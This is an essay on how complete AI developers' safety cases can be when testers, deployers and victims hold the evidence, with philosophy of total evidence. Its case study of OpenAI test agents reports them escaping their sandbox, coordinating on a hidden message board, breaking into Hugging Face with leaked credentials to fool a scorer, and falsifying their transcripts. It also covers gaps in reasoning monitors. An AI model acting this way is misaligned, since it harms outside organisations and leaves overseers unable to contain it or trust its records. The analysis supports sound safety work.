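# Completeness of AI developers' safety cases when outside testers and deployers hold the evidence

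## Safety cases and the parties that hold evidence about an AI model

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for concluding that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Usually the organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, a separate team or an outside body reviews it, and a board or a regulator relies on it to decide whether to go ahead. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and defence have worked this way for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and several developers of advanced AI models have been adapting the method to AI, where the decision may be whether to train a model, let staff use it or release it to the public.

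A particular difficulty in applying safety cases to AI is that, after a model is released, much of the evidence about how it behaves accumulates in the records of customers who connect it to their own software and data. A company that runs a reactor, by contrast, monitors its operation directly.

### Where the practice comes from

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the fire at the Windscale reactor eight years earlier. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces their spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, to the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. Regulators had previously checked compliance with detailed rules. With safety cases, they set a safety goal and left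 the operator, who knew the technology better, to show how it met that goal. The most quoted definition, from a British defence standard, ties the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment".

The author of a safety case bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the author shows otherwise. A developer therefore cannot count the absence of bad news in its favour unless it can also show that bad news would have reached it.

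Safety cases have a mixed record. The official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. Practitioners mostly think the method works, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the world that the author wants the reader to accept. An argument is the reasoning that connects a broad claim to narrower ones. Evidence consists of observable facts, such as test scores or records of a procedure, that support the narrowest claims directly. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A safety case also needs a scope (the version of the system, its safeguards and who can use it) and an objective that defines "safe enough", for instance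 that the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a version of the claim that a model cannot materially help a cyberattacker. It first narrows the claim to a particular attacker, method and target: with the model's help, a technically minded non-expert still cannot find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. Nobody can test that directly, so it replaces the real attack with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. It argues that if the model cannot raise a novice's score above the apprentice's on these exercises, it cannot make the novice better than the apprentice at a real attack either, provided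 the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough. The evidence is the scores and records showing that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability by giving it tools, better prompts and extra training.

One defeater concerns whether testers have tried hard enough to equip the model. They judge this by watching public leaderboards and programmers' forums for better methods, but Goemans and colleagues note that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. A criminal group might, for example, have written software around the model that doubles its success at finding weaknesses. The claim could then be false even though the developer's scores are genuine, and the developer could not tell from its own files. The template's remedy is a conservative pass mark, which helps only if the margin is larger than the improvement, whose size the developer has to guess. The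 template includes two similar defeaters. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of attacks to test may be too short, and a hostile state may own a private collection of software flaws that would train the model better than anything the testers have.

Whenever an argument splits a claim into parts, it also needs a completeness claim, which states that no parts are missing. Goemans and colleagues ask for outside experts to support this claim for the choice of attacks. Elsewhere they assume completeness, for example that they have identified every key way in which testers could underestimate the model. They acknowledge this and describe the uncertainty over what an analysis has missed as "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

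### What developers publish today

Each of the documents that AI developers routinely publish provides part of what a safety case needs. A safety framework is a company's policy for all its advanced models. It names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and lists the precautions that each threshold triggers. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A safety case for one model would have to show that the company carried out the plans in its framework, and also explain why staying below the thresholds keeps the risk acceptable.

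A system card accompanies a model's release and reports how the model performed in tests. According to Buhl and colleagues, system cards arguably already contain an argument from inability (that the model is too weak to do serious harm), but the reader has to piece it together.

The risk report comes closest to a safety case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a trial version in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), along with two reviews of it. Anthropic continued partly because test results were no longer enough to show whether a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Its first regular risk report followed in February 2026 and concentrated on a few catastrophic risks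 that Anthropic considered especially salient.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls for a report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence on what the models can do and tend to do, the precautions in place, the overall level of risk and why the benefits justify it. These are most of the elements of a safety case. The evidence must include the results of internal and (as appropriate) external evaluations, and other evidence that Anthropic considered, but the policy does not require the report to address what outsiders may know that Anthropic has not seen. Each report has a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic "does not guarantee completeness" about anything later. Anthropic may also redact material to honour contracts with third parties, so a report may leave out an outside finding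 that Anthropic has seen.

The research organisation GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case closer to the textbook form, which argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, praises the case's clarity. But the reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm", a statement of whether "the model" includes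 its tools and memory, or an account of which staff would use it and for what. They also could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release the model or was only a research exercise. The case assumed that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers challenged this premise with a publicly known example, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 without any stealth.

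Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly make their argument at the moment of release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain a case from first design until the system is scrapped. The timing matters because users, deployers and victims can only start gathering evidence about a released model after that moment. Most safety cases also don't give readers the means to spot gaps. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that many kinds of AI safety case don't state how independent or recent the evidence is, or how much it covers.

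### Who holds the evidence

Deployers, the organisations that run a model or a product built on it, also have trouble supporting their safety claims. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working alongside people. The company could build its safety argument on a ready-made case for the model, much as an aircraft maker builds on the engine maker's, but AI developers do not currently supply one. Deployers therefore have to work without the developer's reasoning, and developers also lack what deployers learn from experience. The table lists who else holds evidence and the main obstacle for each, though most face more than one.

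| Holder | Typical evidence | Main reason it may not reach the developer's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, training records, logs of its own use of the model | Not noticed: the records exist, but nobody has read them with the right question in mind |
| Contracted testers | Ways around safeguards, transcripts of test runs, faults in the test set-up | Contract: testers answer the agreed questions, and duties to other clients may stop them from adding more |
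| Independent researchers | Newly found weaknesses, often in several companies' models at once | No address to send it to, or no sign that anyone reads what arrives there |
| Government institutes | Tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks | Secrecy |
| Cloud platforms and deployers | Logs of the model at work with tools and permissions that the developer never tried | Privacy: the logs contain customers' and employees' data |
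| Users | Dangerous answers, actions nobody asked for, near misses | Not noticed: each user sees one odd event and no pattern |
| Victims of incidents | Server logs, stolen passwords, records of losses | Not traced to the model: the intrusion looks like any other |
| Rival developers | The same failure in their own models, attacks that work on everyone's | Competition |

Evidence about a single incident can be spread across half of these rows. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and, through a misconfiguration, left them connected to the internet. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package,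 and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. The partner had the faulty set-up, PyPI had the package, the owners of the fifteen systems had whatever their machines recorded, and Anthropic had the transcript, which was the only evidence that tied the package to a model. Anthropic found the incident by searching its own records and then notified the people affected.

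### Three gaps

Evidence can be missing from a safety case because the developer has it and leaves it out, because somebody else has it, or because nobody has gathered it.

The four incidents show how a developer can leave evidence out unintentionally. Anthropic began going through its transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a batch of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The fourth incident came to light in August, when staff were assembling material for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose risks the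 February report assessed, and Anthropic had held the transcript since then. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

A second example concerns safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February.

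Some evidence did not exist, so no other party could have supplied it. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted bounds, so its pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. Goemans and colleagues face the same problem with kinds of cyberattack that have not yet been invented, and fall back on monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching this evidence directly to the claim without arguing why it is enough.

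A developer can close the other two gaps, at least in part, by reading its files more carefully and running more tests. To obtain evidence that others hold, it depends on someone outside noticing the event, connecting it to the model, and being free and willing to report it. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's own tests, according to another letter from Rep. Casar's office. That incident was not among the four that Anthropic found by searching its own records. A developer also cannot tell on its own how much evidence it is missing, but it still has a duty to judge a conclusion on all the relevant evidence, whoever holds it.

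The gaps affect one another. OpenAI's disclosure came just before Anthropic opened its own transcripts, and preparing files for METR exposed the incident that the first search had missed. Outside evidence can therefore be useful beyond the facts it contains, because a developer can use it to decide where to look in records it already has.

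## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: who knew what, and when

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026, which preceded Anthropic's search, depended on another company's records. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was behind it. OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, did not know it had happened. After OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the two companies took three more days to realise that they were investigating the same event.

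The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access, though it could install software packages from an internal server. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

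### Early signs inside OpenAI

Most of the known dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. They are the dates when events happened, but in many cases nobody at OpenAI noticed those events until the investigation in July and August.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through it. That same day, in unrelated research, agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no link between this repository and the July intrusion, but its agents had left traces on Hugging Face's platform six weeks before the intrusion.

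Some staff saw parts of this as it happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network traffic. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. However, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

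On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and it stopped working. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which incidentally cleared the message board. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, and on 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed.

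By then people at OpenAI had seen the message board at least twice and unauthorised internet access at least once. The leaders responsible for handling the 5 July incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the software flaw they knew about. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary post it published the same day uses "should" instead of "could". Neither document explains why the late-May observation went no further, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

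### Two investigations of one intrusion

Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how the attacker had entered, which kinds of credentials it had taken and how it had spread over a weekend. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions, had concluded that a swarm of AI agents was responsible, and had gone to the police. It could not name the model, but supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one without any. Both guesses were wrong, and the company did not raise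 the possibility that the agents came from a developer's own safety test.

Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the log. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. A victim without the hardware or skill to do that could not have interpreted the log.

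OpenAI saw the disclosure and got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data.

The answer came through an alert two days later that did not concern Hugging Face. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that afternoon. They then searched files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

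On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI went public the next day.

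Each company had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face pieced them together from its own platform logs and from agents' logs that it recovered from a hijacked machine elsewhere, so it knew what the intruder had done and taken. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and the message board, and it knew what the test was. But it could not tell from the credentials in the storage account that anyone had broken in anywhere. Hugging Face could not conclude from the server name that OpenAI was the source, since an outside attacker who had hijacked OpenAI's server would have left the same trace.

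OpenAI was in a somewhat better position, though, because its files contained the answer. One agent had written in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", but nobody had read it. OpenAI had monitors that scan agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That test favours the monitors, since OpenAI had by then tuned them on the behaviour in this incident. But the agents wrote so plainly that even a fairly crude monitor should have caught something.

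### How outside investigators changed the account

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and that all the evidence indicated they did so to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face drew the same inference in its timeline a week later. For most of the following month, Hugging Face's account was more complete than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven-bullet update that OpenAI posted alongside it. OpenAI first publicly described the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

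By then OpenAI had also given outside investigators access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model.

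It also revised the agents' supposed motive. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden string, or flag, for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route. Many of them had tasks that had no such route. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the route, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI's summary post broadly agrees with this account, but its technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR had not seen either document in advance.

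The agents' motive matters for a safety case. A developer can respond to agents that steal answers by keeping the answers out of reach, but agents that want to fool a scorer have a reason to tamper with the record of their actions, and these agents tried to. METR found clear interest in tampering in at least 20% of the transcripts, and in about 7%, agents had made the transcript show a different action from the one they took. All the cases METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out subtler tampering, and transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent has done.

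Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They read, mostly by proxy, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit on OpenAI's models.

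They needed the credit because three people could not read that much text in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have caught any lies.

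On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, METR took 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts it had selected held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

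For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler selection rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. This time METR traced 93 messages out of 100 to the exact action that produced them, and probably found the author of six more. The fuller set also changed the findings, since METR learned only on this visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the first set in an obvious and reasonable way, but it lacked more than two-thirds of the activity.

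### The dispute over the terms

OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they saw dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

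The agreement did not allow the investigators to assess whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's handling of the incident, and the later break-in to its own infrastructure. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own staff. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

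Critics of the arrangement object that a company under investigation should not choose the dates and the questions, edit the result and then decide whether to invite the investigators back. METR's account gives this objection some support. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

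In OpenAI's defense, it gave METR more access than the two days on site originally planned. When METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back, and then back again with four times as many transcripts. It did this during its own investigation, and the additional data produced findings that reflected poorly on OpenAI. METR also opened its report with a redaction statement, a public note on whether withheld information mattered to its conclusions. METR wrote that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions".

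The assurance in that statement covers only the answers to seven questions. It does not cover why the observations of late May and 27 June failed to reach the leaders who needed them, because nobody outside OpenAI was allowed to ask. The public has only OpenAI's word on that point, which matters more to a safety case than the agents' motives do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. METR did see the instructions, and confirms that they told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

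### A safety case written on 15 July

This section reconstructs a hypothetical safety case that OpenAI could have written for its testing environment on 15 July, two days after the intrusion ended and one day before Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI mentions no such document in its accounts of the incident. The claims below are inferred from what it has since written about how it understood the environment at the time.

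The main claim would have been that OpenAI could safely test a model's hacking ability with safeguards off, because the environment would contain whatever the model did. Four narrower claims would probably have supported it.

| Claim | Likely support on 15 July | Contrary evidence in OpenAI's own records | Evidence held outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Earlier tests of the environment; the repairs of 5 and 6 July | Internet access that staff saw in late May; new connections from 8 July | Hugging Face's logs of the intrusion |
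| Agents work separately | A separate container for each run | The message board, which staff saw in late May and on 27 June; its successor from 8 July | Agents' logs that Hugging Face recovered from the hijacked machine |
| Staff would notice a breakout and stop the run | The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which both led to investigations | The advice on 27 June to let the run continue; no monitoring of agents' reasoning in these tests | The dates of the attack, which went on for three days without OpenAI noticing |
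| The tests have harmed nobody outside | No complaint from anyone | Stolen Hugging Face credentials on the message board | Hugging Face's assessment of the damage |

An honest author could have written this case after consulting the leaders of the 5 July response, who knew about a software flaw and its repair but not about the message board. The repair would have been the most persuasive item in the case and also the most misleading. It was real, and OpenAI had documented it. The logs also seemed to confirm it, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, but another attempt succeeded less than two days later.

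The third column of the table has contrary evidence in every row, so OpenAI could in principle have discovered from its own files that the safety case was wrong. The evidence in the last column would have been much harder to overlook, because a company's compromised production system leaves little doubt that containment failed. But on 15 July Hugging Face had no way of knowing whom to tell.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. As a customer, OpenAI naturally read the news as a possible victim, but it was also running tens of thousands of agents with hacking skills and reduced safeguards. A safety case could have helped if somebody had been responsible for checking its claims against such news. When OpenAI later gathered transcripts for METR, it searched for Hugging Face's domain name, among other things. It could have run that search without difficulty on the day of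 the disclosure.

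## The requirement to reason from all the evidence

A safety case for OpenAI's testing environment written on 15 July would have missed evidence in OpenAI's own transcripts and in Hugging Face's logs. Philosophers of science generally agree that people should not ignore evidence they already have. They agree much less about what someone should conclude when other people have evidence that she lacks, and AI developers are usually in that position.

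### Carnap's rule

In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was developing an inductive logic, a theory of how strongly one set of statements supports another. One can use such a theory to calculate how strongly any set of statements, even a very one-sided one, supports a hypothesis. In *On the application of inductive logic*, Carnap (1947) discussed how people should use the theory. In a 1950 book he gave the formulation that other philosophers quote, that anyone applying inductive logic must judge a hypothesis on the total evidence available. Philosophers call this the total evidence requirement.

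Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, shows that without this requirement, probabilistic arguments with true premises can reach contradictory conclusions. Almost all patients with a streptococcus infection recover quickly if they get penicillin. John Jones has the infection and has had penicillin, so he is almost certain to recover quickly. But Jones also belongs to other groups of patients, and Hempel shows how to construct one in which almost nobody recovers quickly. By the same reasoning, Jones is almost certain not to recover quickly. Deductive arguments can't conflict in this way, because if two of them reach contradictory conclusions, at least one has a false premise. With probabilistic reasoning, someone can argue strongly for either side by choosing which true facts to mention. An author could therefore write a thoroughly misleading safety case in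 which every statement is true.

The requirement removes the conflict, since one body of evidence cannot make both a hypothesis and its negation highly probable. It also rules out basing a decision on evidence that the reasoner knows is "selectively biased", in Hempel's phrase.

Hempel allows a reasoner to leave out evidence that makes no difference. If *h* is the hypothesis, *e*₁ the evidence she uses, *e*₂ the rest and *c* the degree of support, she may omit *e*₂ when

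$$c(h,\; e_1 \cdot e_2) = c(h,\; e_1)$$

Every safety case depends on this exception, because no author cites all the evidence. But an author can check that *e*₂ makes no difference only if she has seen it or has good grounds for a view about its contents.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, sees no need for a separate rule requiring people to reason from all their evidence. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and nobody asked to estimate a friend's life expectancy could write down everything relevant they know. Suppes also argues that a person whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability can draw inferences from them without first asking whether she has considered everything. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, replies that real people do not reason so perfectly. They recall a few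 facts that seem relevant and judge from those, so they need a rule that requires them to recall the others. People who write safety cases work in much the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* interprets Carnap's rule as covering evidence available to the scientist "or her scientific community". Scientists publish most of what they find, so the evidence available to one scientist is nearly the same as the evidence available to her community. Testers and deployers often keep their findings confidential, so whose evidence counts as available matters more for a safety case than it does in science.

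### Good's theorem

The rule also needs a justification. The philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out in 1957 that, on a theory like Carnap's, a probability based on part of the evidence is just as correct, relative to that part, as a probability based on all of it. Such a theory therefore doesn't explain why someone betting on a horse should use everything she knows instead of just the jockey's name. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and finds forerunners in the work of Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

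Suppose that someone must choose one of several acts *A*ⱼ, and that the result depends on which of several hypotheses *H*ᵢ is true. Let *u*ᵢⱼ be the value to her of act *A*ⱼ if *H*ᵢ is true. If she chooses now, the most she can expect is

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\, u_{ij}$$

Suppose that she can instead make a free observation first, with possible results *E*ₖ. Once she sees the result, she will revise her probabilities and choose the act that then looks best. Before she looks, she can expect

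$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\, u_{ij}$$

Good proved that *V*(look) is never smaller than *V*(now). By Bayes' rule, *P*(*E*ₖ)*P*(*H*ᵢ | *E*ₖ) equals *P*(*H*ᵢ)*P*(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ). Write *f*(*j*,*k*) for the sum over *i* of *P*(*H*ᵢ)*P*(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ)*u*ᵢⱼ, which is the share of act *A*ⱼ's expected value that comes from cases where the result is *E*ₖ. Then

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k) = V_{\text{now}}$$

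On the left she picks the best act for each result, and on the right she picks one act for all of them. Looking first cannot lower her expected value, because she can still choose the same act for every result. It raises her expected value unless one act is best for every result.

Schurz considers a hiker deciding whether to pack an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Carrying it therefore has an expected value of −0.2, so the hiker should leave it. But if the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 2.8. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance is 15% and the hiker should still leave the umbrella at home. It follows that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen, so checking it raises the hiker's expected value from 0 to 0.175.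 All of the gain comes from the rare reading that changes the decision. Adverse findings about an AI model can be valuable in the same way, even if most inquiries turn up nothing.

Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, while Carnap's rule is about evidence a person already has. Good addressed this difference by comparing existing evidence to a set of records and arguing that consulting a record is itself an observation. The comparison is nearly literal for companies. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July 2026, it made an observation in Good's sense, although it had held some of the transcripts for months.

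Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes the observation is free. For an AI developer, it seldom is. METR's reading of OpenAI's transcripts, for example, was expensive even after OpenAI had handed them over. When an observation is not free, a developer has to weigh its cost against the expected improvement in its decision.

Good's theorem also assumes that making the observation doesn't change the decision problem. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Similarly, a red team looking for a way around a model's safeguards can end up with a working attack that somebody could steal. A developer that learns of a serious flaw may also have to disclose it, and so lose the option of a quiet release. It may then do better, by its own standards, not to look. Schurz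 stresses that the theorem holds for every utility function, including one that gives no weight to harm to strangers. The theorem therefore gives a developer less reason to seek bad news than it first appears to, unless somebody else can hold the developer to account for not seeking it.

Finally, the person has to expect that she will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best act. A company that has settled on a release date and will explain away whatever the testers find gains nothing by hearing from them. Skyrms adds that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about facts the act cannot influence. Even when every condition holds, the theorem is about averages, so a true piece of evidence can still mislead. For example, OpenAI's repair of its package server was genuine, but it would have been misleading evidence in a safety case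 of 15 July.

### Evidence that other people have

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes discussed Bernoulli's maxim that we should take into account all the information we have, and Locke's that we should get all the information we can. Torsell reports that Keynes doubted that even the two together were enough. Neither maxim helps someone who has tried and failed to get a piece of evidence but still has to decide what to believe.

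Benton observes in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had* that epistemologists have mostly concentrated on the evidence a believer possesses. The debate about evidence a believer lacks goes back to Gilbert Harman's 1973 chapter *Evidence One Does Not Possess*. In one of his examples, a woman reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates, afraid of a coup, have denied it on television, and by chance she is one of the few people who missed the broadcast. Her belief is true and well grounded, but Harman holds that she does not know the leader is dead, because there is evidence all around her that she does not have.

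The woman has no idea that the denials exist, but Nathan Ballantyne, in a 2015 paper and in his 2019 book *Knowing Our Limits*, considers people who know they are missing something. Milburn, in *Unpossessed evidence*, illustrates the problem with a reader called Pat, who finds B. F. Skinner's case for behaviourism convincing and can answer every objection she thinks of. She then hears that Noam Chomsky attacked the theory and that some psychologists and linguists found the attack persuasive. She has not read Chomsky, yet her confidence now seems unreasonable. Ballantyne's explanation depends on whether a person's evidence is a fair sample of all the evidence there is. A sample is fair if the process that produced it gave every possible sample of that size an equal chance of being drawn. Pat has read Skinner and little else, so she has no reason to think hers is fair.

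This argument requires no new rule, because Pat's evidence already includes the fact that Chomsky's criticisms exist. Similarly, if a developer knows that a government institute has tested its model but has not seen the results, that fact belongs in the safety case.

One objection is that this argument would undermine almost every belief on a disputed subject, since there are always books one has not read. The equal-chances test is also very strict, and nobody's evidence passes it outside a well-run survey. It seems more sensible to ask whether the way the evidence was gathered favoured one conclusion. A red team paid to find failures gathers a sample biased towards failure, which makes a clean result more reassuring. If findings reach the developer only with its customers' permission, the sample may be biased towards safety, which would make a clean result less reassuring.

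Sanford Goldberg writes about evidence that a person should have had but neither has nor suspects exists. A doctor who has stopped reading medical journals, for example, may keep prescribing a drug that her colleagues now know is dangerous. Her belief that the drug is safe fits everything she has read, but her patients rely on her to keep up with the research, and are entitled to. In Goldberg's view, the evidence she should have had can still count against her belief, which philosophers call normative defeat.

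The usual objection is that the doctor was negligent in her reading, but her belief was reasonable given what she had read. Harman's examples do not settle the matter either. Goldberg points out in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman regarded them as Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. On that reading, missing evidence can take away knowledge without removing justification. Anyone who wants to conclude that it also removes justification has to accept normative defeat, which remains a minority doctrine. Hilary Kornblith made a related argument in 1982, that justification depends on how a person came by her evidence as well as on what it supports.

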